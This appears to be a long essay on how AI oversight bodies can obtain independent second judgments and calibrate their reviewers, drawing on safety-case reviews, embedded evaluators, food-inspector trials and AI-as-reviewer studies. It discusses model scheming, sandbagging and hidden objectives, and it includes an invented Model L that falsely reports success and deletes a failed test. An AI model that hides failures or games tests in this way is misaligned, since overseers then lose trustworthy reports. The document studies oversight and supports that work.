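A second opinion adds little if the second reviewer has already heard the first. Take two reviewers who would each miss 20% of dangers on their own. If the second simply copies the first in four cases out of nine, both miss a danger 11% of the time. The pair who shared a blind spot had the same rate, and the two pairs' records would show the same number of agreements and joint mistakes. Having the reviewers work separately stops the copying and cuts joint misses to 4%. With a shared blind spot, joint misses stay at 11% even when the reviewers work separately, so the body has to find a reviewer with different information or training.

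*Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) models people and AI agents who review work together. In this model, public records can fail to show whether two reviewers agree because of shared errors or because one copied the other. Wang notes that a timestamp doesn't settle this, because it shows when someone published an opinion, not what they had read by then.

An oversight body should handle real cases as it would a noise audit, with each reviewer filing a verdict and reasons before any discussion. The system should also log which documents each reviewer had opened by then. A unanimous panel of three may reflect only one person's judgment, so the body should keep the first opinions alongside the final ones. Someone can then check later whether evidence or a colleague's seniority changed reviewers' minds.

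### Six readers of one safety case

A 2026 review of a Google DeepMind safety case is one of the few public examples of several people separately reading the same frontier AI argument. In 2025, DeepMind's researchers had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). They claimed that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed this model had neither.

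*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes how six people reviewed the safety case for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in all. Each first read it alone and wrote down their doubts and whether they thought it was complete. They then divided the detailed work. For example, two members each checked the logic of one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work.

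The team found that the first claim lacked support. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither incident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks. The team judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

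In their first readings, the participants agreed that the case was clearly incomplete. There is less evidence that they agreed on specific concerns. Barrett and colleagues report that many of the problems they later worked out in more detail were already visible in the first notes, "at least when aggregated" across the team, and that members with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more. They don't count how many people raised each concern. The participants had also all studied the same two review methods the week before, so some of their agreement may come from that training.

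A count would have been useful, because the overlap between two separate readings can be used to estimate how many problems both readers missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. If one reader finds 12 problems, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The readers found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. If there are kinds of problem that neither reader can recognize, the true number is higher.

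The first notes also helped at the end, when the team returned to them and found several significant points that six weeks of structured work had not developed further. One was that DeepMind had treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do. A team that had started with a group discussion might have lost these points.

The reviewers also had to define "severe harm" themselves, because DeepMind hadn't. They set the threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Another team could have set a different threshold and reached a different verdict on the same evidence, so a second judge adds less consistency when the first has left a key term undefined.

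The review was a real second judgment, but it couldn't affect a release. DeepMind's safety case dated from May 2025 and covered immediate successors for only four months, while the review is dated April 27, 2026. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether Google had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it purely as research.

### What Anthropic's trust can demand

On April 29, 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees generally elect most of the board, a way to get a second opinion on the company's Risk Reports. Version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy let the trust request an external review of a report and approve the company's choice of reviewers. Under the current version, the company must carry out any review the trust requests, which can cover the whole report or some sections and be public or private. thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*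 that the trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report.

The trust also helps decide when a heavily redacted report on a "highly capable" model must undergo outside review. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each judge that the redactions are significant, and it appears that any one of them can trigger the review. This makes sense because an unnecessary review does little harm. But the rule applies only once the company has judged the model highly capable.

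Outside reviewers receive a report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, and within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report. It may also divide a report among reviewers by expertise, so a report with three outside reviewers could have just one outside opinion on each chapter.

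The trust provides a real second judgment only when marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead, because both it and the board must then approve. If the chief executive and the officer can each withhold approval, they work like the pair in which either can block. But their errors are probably far from independent, because they read the same report and the same internal comments, and Amodei and Kaplan both co-founded the company.

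### METR's second reading

METR has come closest to giving a second judgment on Anthropic's own question. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR staff examined the private version of the August report and other internal data. They agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. They also concluded that the public report "overall understates" how fast progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

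Two groups had judged the same case and partly disagreed, which is what redundancy is meant to reveal. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though nothing published shows that METR's view changed the company's position.

METR's reviews aren't blind. For its earlier review of the February report, METR drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review and on answers to more than two dozen questions. Such material helps outside reviewers find the weak points quickly, but they can't form a separate first opinion unless they write one down before reading the material. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers list the ways a model could cause harm, and guess which parts of the argument are weakest, before they read the developer's list and argument.

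METR gives the public a second judgment besides Anthropic's, but outsiders can't easily check it. In its wider assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish, the former Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said the details could show rivals how to speed up.

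### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that METR staff had begun working inside the company. The aim, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public.

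Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. It has the most limited of three tiers of access and needs approval to publish.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the embedded METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. An examiner's rating has legal consequences for the bank, while METR's report has none for Anthropic. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague, so the team will know far more than an outsider, but through daily contact it may gradually come to see the risks as Anthropic's staff do. METR's researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's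 work. This restriction protects confidential information, and it could also preserve a separate opinion within METR.

OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors on November 16, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms. A six-person team from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will spend four months testing four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their overseers and that OpenAI would detect reasoning behind subversion. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI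 safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI's four assessors each address a different question, so they provide little redundancy. Apollo's and METR's work may overlap, since both are looking for models that act against their developers' intentions. On most points OpenAI will have one outside opinion, and on some none. thezvi points out that nobody is checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

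Limits on conversation also affect what the assessors can find. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that they can't see OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo's team must involve the company before talking in substance with employees the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots". An assessor who sees only what the company selects will tend to share the company's errors. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

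Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

### Judgment or advice

An outsider can form a genuine second judgment and still have no say in the decision. This table separates the two.

| Arrangement | Judges the same question as the company? | Can stop a release? |
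|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board and trust, when marginal risk matters | Yes | Yes |
| External review at the trust's request | Yes, for the parts it covers | No |
| METR's review of the August Risk Report | Yes, for one section | No |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Yes, on risks and the company's practices | No |
| Apollo, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | In part, within an agreed scope | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No, it mainly helps researchers improve models | No |
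| Barrett and colleagues on DeepMind | Yes | No, and it came too late to advise |

Only the board and the trust have both. The others advise on the release, although the public may read METR's and Apollo's advice. OpenAI has described independent evaluations as a supplement to those it runs under its Preparedness Framework.

A second reviewer's advice helps only if the decision-maker takes it. In the example with independent errors, a second reviewer who could block cut misses from 20% to 4%. If that reviewer can only advise, and the decision-maker heeds half the objections, the pair misses 12% (0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5)). Publishing the advice probably makes a company heed more of it, because ignoring a public warning is embarrassing. A company could go further and still keep the final decision if it promised to wait for the outside opinion and to publish its reasons whenever it overrides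 one.

### Who stands in, and who pays

None of these outsiders could take over if a deciding officer left. Anthropic commits to maintaining the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, but its governance rules name no deputy to make decisions. They provide alternatives to the officer only for complaints. Staff can take a suspected breach to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member. McCandlish, a former officer, could perhaps step in, but Anthropic has since rewritten most of the policy.

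OpenAI's framework allows the chief executive to designate someone else to decide, but doesn't specify who that is or how they prepare. Rotating the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group should at least leave some former chairs at the company. Google DeepMind assigns approval to councils, which can continue after one member leaves if the others know enough about the case.

At little cost, the body could name a deputy who writes a private verdict on every fourth case before learning the officer's. This would keep the deputy in practice and give the body a small, continuous noise audit. Once the deputy has learned from the officer's answers, though, their agreement is weaker evidence that either is right.

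Second judgments by outsiders take more staff time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or more than six person-months on one question at one company. Second opinions on ten models a year would occupy three or four people full-time if each took four person-months, as the DeepMind review did. A frontier developer can easily afford the salaries, but a three-month wait for each verdict would be much harder to accept, which is a reason to involve reviewers while a model is still in training.

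Oversight bodies have more trouble finding qualified people than money. Paul Christiano, a senior adviser at the US testing centre, has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation states that in his government role he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government loses his judgment on every company's models. METR now examines both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its methods have a blind spot, both companies will share it, and so may an AI model that either of them uses as an extra reviewer.

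A body that uses majority voting can save effort by adding a third reviewer only when the first two disagree, because otherwise the third vote can't change the result. In the example, the first two disagree on 32% of dangerous models and 18% of safe ones, or about 19% overall if one model in ten is dangerous. The body therefore needs an average of 2.2 reviews per model instead of 3, and reaches the same verdicts. The third reviewer shouldn't know that the first two disagreed, or which of them thought the model was safe.

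## Calibration: bringing reviewers into line

A third reviewer can break the tie when two disagree about a model, but the next pair may disagree over the same point. Calibration exercises try to reduce such disagreement, which a noise audit only measures, by getting reviewers to apply the same criteria in the same way. Reviewers judge a case separately, compare their answers, find out why they differ, and amend the written guidance so that the same difference is less likely to return.

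### Why the same rules produce different verdicts

Some of the best evidence comes from *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), a study of food safety inspectors in King County, Washington, by the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho. The inspectors all worked under one food code, but two of them disagreed about whether to record a violation when they watched the same Seattle restaurant make Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs. Ho describes the case in an essay with Becky Elias, who managed the county's food programme.

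Inspectors differed in how they judged the size of a risk and interpreted the code, which isn't surprising when the federal model code runs to nearly 800 pages. Some also preferred to explain a problem to the cook instead of writing it up, so two inspectors could agree that a fault mattered and still file different reports. They usually worked alone, and one said this left them stuck in their own way of thinking.

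High stakes don't remove such differences. Ho cites a study of forty nuclear inspectors whose rates of detecting violations ranged from under 10% to over 60%.

Calibration can't fix every cause of inconsistent judgment. *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports research suggesting that simple changes to inspectors' schedules would uncover hundreds of thousands of overlooked violations a year in the United States. If a reviewer misses something at the end of a fourteen-hour day before a launch, the oversight body should change the workload rather than the criterion.

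### One session, from first scores to a new criterion

In this invented example, a company wants Model L to write software with little supervision. Under the oversight body's criterion, reviewers rate how likely a model is to hide its failures, from 1 to 5. If the rating is 4 or above, a person must check all the model's work. Testers gave Model L 200 tasks. It failed 30 and reported success on 6 of those.

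Four reviewers read the file and send their scores to an organiser, who reveals them all at once. After a discussion, they score again in private.

| Reviewer | First score | Reason | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 2 | 6 false reports in 200 tasks is only 3% | 3 |
| Tom | 2 | The same | 2 |
| Priya | 4 | 6 false reports in 30 failures is 20% | 4 |
| Luis | 5 | In one transcript, the model deleted a test it had failed | 4 |

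The organiser first asks whether everyone saw the same facts. Maya hadn't opened the transcript that worried Luis, so she reads it and raises her score. Priya points out that the instructions for that task allowed the model to delete outdated tests, so Luis lowers his. The average score stays at 3.25, but the variance falls from 1.69 to 0.69.

More facts about Model L won't settle the rest, because Tom and Priya are dividing by different numbers and the criterion doesn't specify which to use. The rule's owner chooses failed tasks. A model can hide a failure only when it has failed, and dividing by all tasks would make it look more honest just because the tasks were easy. The revised criterion reads:

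*Divide false reports of success by failed tasks, using at least 20 failures. No false reports scores 1, up to 5% scores 2, up to 15% scores 3, and anything higher scores 4. Add a point if the model removed evidence of a failure without permission.*

Model L now scores 4, so a person must check its work. If the body had averaged the four scores instead, no one would have had to check it.

Agreement on Model L proves little at this stage because everyone has heard the answer. The organiser therefore hands out a fresh file on Model M, which falsely reported success on 4 of the 40 tasks it failed (10%). Three reviewers give it a 3. Luis gives it a 4 because the model left an error message out of its summary, which he counts as removing evidence. The guidance needs another sentence to settle whether such an omission counts, and the body has learned this before the question could decide a real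 case.

### Food inspectors in pairs

The King County trial tested a similar process on real inspections. Ho and Elias randomly assigned half of the inspectors to peer review, while the other half carried on as before. For 16 weeks, each inspector in the peer-review group spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague from the group. According to *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar* (Elias 2017), the pairs visited full-service restaurants outside either inspector's usual area and took turns leading. Both scored every visit separately, then compared results. The group also met weekly to work through the parts of the code that had caused the most disagreement.

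Ho and Elias (2019) report in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that the paired inspectors cited major code items differently in 60% of their joint inspections, even when they agreed on the food risks. That figure counts inspections with at least one difference, so the inspectors could still have agreed on most items. For example, if two inspectors agreed 98% of the time on each item of a hypothetical 45-item form, they would still differ on at least one item in about 60% of visits. But a single difference can change a restaurant's rating.

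Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups carried out on their own. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17% to 19% more violations. It also appeared to reduce the differences between inspectors, mainly because those who had rarely cited violations began to cite more.

That is a fall in level noise. The solo inspections show much less about pattern noise, because the inspectors visited different restaurants. The higher counts were probably also more accurate, since inspectors in this department had been recording far fewer hand-washing violations than federal observers saw. The trial measured violations, so it doesn't show whether fewer people fell ill.

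In the weekly meetings, Elias also had staff break down a rule that lets kitchens keep some food unrefrigerated for up to four hours. They split it into five requirements and decided how much discretion an inspector had on each. Inspectors had no discretion over whether the food was thrown away in time, but some over how a kitchen marked its containers. Staff then applied these decisions to short scenarios. A kitchen that followed the rule but couldn't find its written procedures could pass the first time, with a note to check at the next visit. A kitchen with no procedures, no discard time and no known starting temperature could not pass. An AI oversight body could mark up its own criteria in the same way, so that a new reviewer knows which ones colleagues expect everyone to apply uniformly and which leave room for judgment.

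The county then extended monthly or bimonthly peer review to all its food inspectors and wrote standards for common violations that they scored inconsistently. Elias estimated that this would take each inspector 44 extra hours a year, or 2% of working time. The trial had used a day a week, so its results don't show how well the less frequent reviews work.

Ho and Elias acknowledge that substantial differences between inspectors remained. When the county introduced public restaurant ratings in 2017, it averaged four inspections and compared restaurants with others in the same postal area, partly to offset differences in inspectors' strictness. But the ratings seem to have made inspectors more reluctant to cite critical violations. People trained to recognise a fault in the same way may still hesitate to record it when the consequences are heavy. A reviewer whose score could halt the launch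 of an AI system is under much greater pressure.

### A quality review that changed nothing

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, tried to improve its judgments by having specialists check them. For nearly 15 years, full-time staff attorneys reviewed a random 5% to 10% of its judges' draft opinions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the board issued it.

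*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared reviewed and unreviewed decisions across nearly 600,000 cases. Cases were selected for review at random, which made the two groups comparable. The study found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often courts overturned the decisions.

The board was meanwhile telling Congress and the public that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. It reached these figures by counting errors very leniently. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019). Veterans tend to appeal the weakest decisions, so this isn't the error rate for all cases, but it suggests the reviewers weren't checking carefully. *Due Process and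 Mass Adjudication*, co-written by David Ames, who had been in charge of the board's quality review, concludes that the board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

The two programmes asked their reviewers different questions. King County inspectors each judged the same kitchen separately, while a board attorney read a finished draft and decided whether it contained a clear enough error. Finding a draft acceptable is much easier than reaching the same conclusion independently. The claimed accuracy of above 90% means that the attorneys left more than nine in ten drafts unchanged.

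King County's inspectors also had nothing to lose by disagreeing. At the board, every error an attorney recorded lowered a number that the board's reputation, and indirectly its funding, depended on. Disagreements in King County were discussed at the next meeting and sometimes led to new guidance that everybody used, while the board's attorneys sent their memos to individual judges.

These explanations are plausible, but the two studies can't prove them because their methods also differ. Ho randomised inspectors and then observed them working alone, so the trial could detect lasting learning. The board randomly selected cases rather than judges. If the memos had taught judges to write better opinions generally, reviewed and unreviewed cases would have improved together, and the comparison would have missed it. A large improvement of this kind is unlikely, because courts later sent back about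 80% of the board's appealed decisions over three recent years, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

GAO also recommended that the board study how consistent its judges were. The board refused, arguing that forcing consistency on judges would interfere with their independence. GAO replied that a study would only show where judges misunderstood the law, so that the board could help them. Reviewers of AI systems could raise the same objection. A calibration session respects their independence if each still decides real cases alone and nobody uses the session to push for a particular verdict.

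### Harder judgments

Restaurant inspections are frequent and fairly simple, and there is less evidence from more complicated decisions. In the 1960s, federal judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn met weekly to discuss sentences before imposing them. According to Ho, one of the Detroit judges reported that the meetings affected the sentence in a third of cases. This shows that experienced judges will change their minds after hearing colleagues, though not that their sentences became more alike. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (2020) reports a randomised trial of peer review for patent applications, which had weaker results and higher costs than its organisers expected.

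Calibration also fails if people can keep their cases out of it. *Higher Bar or Obstacle Course?* reports that staff at a large British public body adjusted the size of their projects to stay just below the threshold for review. The organiser should therefore pick the cases, partly at random.

### Splitting the question and delaying the verdict

Reviewers can also disagree because each forms an overall impression early and then reads the rest of the file in its light. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed the mediating assessments protocol to prevent this, and described it in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). For an AI release, it would work as follows:

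1. Before anyone reads the file, the body lists the handful of separate questions on which the decision depends. They might be the model's dangerous abilities, the strength of its safeguards, the quality of the tests, who will have access, and how quickly the developer could withdraw it.
2. Different people gather the facts on each question and rate it without knowing the other ratings. Where possible they compare the model with earlier ones, because "stronger safeguards than seven of the last ten models" is less open to interpretation than "strong safeguards".
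3. The decision-makers meet and take the questions one at a time. On each, they write down a rating, discuss it, and rate again.
4. They discuss whether to release the model only when all the ratings are in front of them. They may use intuition at this point, and they don't have to follow the average.

In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman described the principle as delaying intuition without eliminating it. The last step still lets people weigh the components differently, as bank examiners did. A body could reduce this variation by setting default weights and asking anyone who departs from them to explain why.

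The idea came from hiring. In the 1950s Kahneman had Israeli army interviewers score recruits on six traits, one at a time, instead of forming a general impression. The total predicted soldiers' later performance better than the old impressions had. So did an intuitive overall rating, as long as interviewers gave it after scoring the traits. Much larger reviews of research also support structured interviews. Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that ratings from structured interviews have a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, against 0.19 for unstructured ones. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in performance that each type of interview accounts for, about 18% for structured interviews and 4% for unstructured ones.

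This is good evidence for structured interviews but only indirect evidence for using the protocol on AI systems. Structured interviews put the same questions to every candidate, so the gain doesn't come only from delaying the verdict. The correlations measure accuracy, not whether two interviewers agree. Employers see within a year or so how a recruit performs and have refined their questions accordingly, but AI reviewers rarely get such feedback. Kahneman called *Noise*, the book that recommends the protocol, premature "in a way", because its authors had worked on the subject for only about six years.

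### Planting faults

A planted test case is a file with a known fault that an organiser slips into reviewers' normal work to see whether they catch it. The organiser might change an old file's summary so that it claims more than the transcripts support, or count crashed test runs as proof that a model lacks an ability. Some files should contain no planted fault; otherwise, a reviewer who objects to everything would get a perfect score.

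The files should arrive unannounced, and most should contain no faults. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching images for a target object missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Reviewers who do well in a training session full of faults may do worse when faults are rare.

Unannounced checks can also change behaviour. *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017) describes an experiment in India in which decoys observed how police officers treated them. The police behaved better, even when their supervisors would never hear the results. Reviewers at an AI oversight body might also read more carefully if any file could be a test.

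A small number of planted faults gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 8 out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Pooling several reviewers' results gives a better estimate for the body as a whole. When a reviewer misses a fault, the body should find out why before blaming the reviewer's skill. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) points out that human review can exist on paper while reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it properly.

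### Certifying new reviewers on old cases

A body can use its archive to test whether new staff apply the standard as their predecessors did. A recruit judges old files with the verdicts removed, then compares their own verdicts and reasons with those on record. The set should include clear cases, borderline ones, and a few in which a tempting reason leads to the wrong verdict.

Ten cases are too few to test a recruit. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10 yes-or-no verdicts, a recruit who is right only 60% of the time still has a 17% chance of passing. With a pass mark of 16 out of 20, that chance falls to 5%, while a recruit who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance of passing. Few bodies have made 20 release decisions, so most of the test would have to come from the smaller questions that recur within reviews.

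Old verdicts can be wrong, so the examiner should grade each recruit's reasons as well as their verdict. If a recruit argues well against a precedent, the body may need to re-examine it. The body also needs to replace the files as they become familiar.

Reviewers should have to pass calibration more than once. At the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, supervisors review new judges' work during the first year, and in some offices all the judges then review one another's work (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021, *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*). The US Food and Drug Administration rechecks each inspector every three years under its standardisation process. An AI oversight body would need to recheck its reviewers much more often, because its criteria and the models change faster. It is also uncertain how much initial training helps, since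 Ho and Sherman found virtually no systematic studies of its effect on officials' decisions.

### Agreeing on a mistake

Calibration can make reviewers agree on the wrong answer. A confident colleague can persuade the others of a mistaken view, which then enters the guidance that every new recruit learns. Ho and colleagues warn in their report on quality assurance that officials who review each other's work may settle on a wrong reading of the rules and approve one another's errors.

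The remedy is to score reviewers against known answers or outcomes, not against each other. Planted faults provide known answers, but only for the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant. Outcomes are better where they exist. A body may never learn whether a release made a catastrophe more likely, but reviewers can predict events it can check within months, such as whether outside testers will get past a model's filter. If all four reviewers thought this unlikely for ten models and it happened to six, they are all underestimating the same risk.

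Oversight bodies should also keep dissent on file. In the invented session, Tom still thinks the body should divide false reports by all tasks. If models that score 4 under the new criterion turn out to be as honest in use as those that score 2, the owner can see from his note what to reconsider. The US Social Security Administration goes further by letting its judges contest the decisions of the appeals body that reviews them. If the two sides can't agree, a panel of two managers from each side discusses the case, and successful objections improve the judge's quality statistics. This gives reviewers a reason to argue with the standard openly instead of quietly ignoring it.

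### What AI bodies have tried

AI researchers have used planted cases to test methods of investigation, but not to test the people who approve releases. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published later that year, the UK AI Security Institute had one team train some models to underperform deliberately, and a second team couldn't reliably identify them. An oversight body could give the same models to its own reviewers.

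No AI oversight body appears to have published results from calibrating its release reviewers, certifying new ones on past cases, or using the mediating assessments protocol. Some may do these things privately, since the work involves confidential files and seldom makes news. The easiest way to start would be with a staff survey like the one Anthropic ran on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Respondents who disagreed could compare their reasons, answer again separately, and write down which part of the question they had understood differently.

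## AI models as reviewers: steady application and its limits

Each new reviewer has to be calibrated from scratch. An oversight body might avoid this by having an AI model apply the written criteria to every case, so that the result no longer depends on who is on staff. The model can also read thousands of transcripts that a person would skim. Parts of this already exist. Claude comments on the risk assessment in Anthropic's Risk Report, and software engineers have designed automated gates that block a release if it misses a written threshold. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of such gates and related tools, and found that many proposed a design but fewer tested one in realistic conditions.

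An experiment that the law professor Eric Posner described in an April 2026 lecture shows the appeal of AI reviewers. Human judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes.

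The proposal to use AI models as reviewers assumes that the model gives the same file the same verdict, that it applies the criteria as their drafters intended, and that people can see when it goes wrong.

### The same file, judged twice

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested how consistently a model could sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, a fairly simple task. Two runs of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, under identical conditions disagreed on 2.8% of questions on average.

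Changing the set-up mattered more. Yorke compared eight reasonable set-ups for the task, which differed in details such as whether they included worked examples. Their accuracy against human coders' labels was similar, from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of questions got different labels under different set-ups. An MP's question about a women's refuge in financial crisis got the label "law and crime" under five set-ups and "social welfare" under three.

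The set-up also affected which answers a person would check. Yorke applied a rule that flags an answer for human review if the model's probability score is below 0.99. Depending on the set-up, the rule flagged from 0.9% to 41% of answers. The exercise was hypothetical, and the method sometimes mistakenly took the score before the model had reached its final answer. But an oversight body could make the same mistake while still promising in its procedures that a human checks every uncertain case.

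Whoever writes the AI reviewer's instructions influences every verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 AI judges on four tasks and reports that rewording a request reduced agreement on every task, by more than normal variation between runs would. If a new staff member tidies up the wording of the instructions, the standard may shift even though the criteria stay the same.

Close comparisons are less stable than topic labels. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 decided which of two answers to each of 500 prompts was better, with temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero. Rerunning the test changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100 because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. A rerun changed 43% of outcomes where the model had rated the two answers equal, compared with about 5% where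 it had strongly preferred one.

When Yorke asked the model for a verdict without any reasoning, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun. But the model also declared a tie on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%. A reviewer can become more consistent just by telling fewer cases apart.

Some models are much more likely than others to give the same verdict when a review is repeated. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports one test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Written criteria don't remove the variation. In a spot check reported in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model marking answers against set criteria repeated its verdict on 71 of 82 items.

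An oversight body can reduce this noise by running the AI reviewer many times on the same case, which would rarely be practical with a person. Suppose the reviewer would demand safeguards for a borderline model in 70% of runs. Two single runs would disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), but two majority votes of 25 independent runs each would disagree only about 3% of the time. The body can also use the 70–30 split as a sign that the case is close.

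Asking a model the same question several times doesn't correct a mistake that it makes every time. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that one small model was right on 46.3% of a set of deliberately tricky comparisons with a single run, and on 48.2% with a majority vote of five runs.

### A new version is a new member of staff

AI reviewers can also become unavailable. During Ayyagari's study, an older version of Gemini disappeared from the cloud platform Ayyagari was using. When an oversight body moves to a new version, it replaces the reviewer for every case, so it needs to run the same handover tests as it would for a human successor.

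In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer versions weren't reliably stricter or better. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, mainly a shift in the overall level of its scores. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than Gemma 3 did, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount couldn't reconcile their scores. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

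Zhang and Yang propose a test that takes about 200 calls to the model, using files whose quality people have already established. The body asks these questions in order:

| Result on the test files | What to do |
|---|---|
| The new version gives most files the same score, or barely separates good from bad | Don't use it |
| The files' ranking changes more than it does when either version is rerun | Keep the old version, or judge the old cases again with the new one |
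| The ranking holds, but over 10% of files move across the pass mark | Adjust the scores |

The test correctly showed that GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 and that its scores needed adjusting, but it understated how often the two versions disagreed. They disagreed about whether a proposal passed in 12.5% of the test files and 33% of a larger set. Adjusting the scores reduced the 33% to 19%, which would still be a lot of changed verdicts for an oversight body. The body should also run the test on the kind of file it reviews, because the Mistral version that failed on research proposals could still tell good computer code from bad.

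Nobody can consult a model after it is withdrawn, whereas a human predecessor can often answer questions after leaving. The body should run the old version on the test files several times before it is withdrawn, and keep the results. It could also choose a model with published weights and run it on its own computers for as long as it likes, though that model would then fall further behind the models it reviews.

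### When models read the same rule differently

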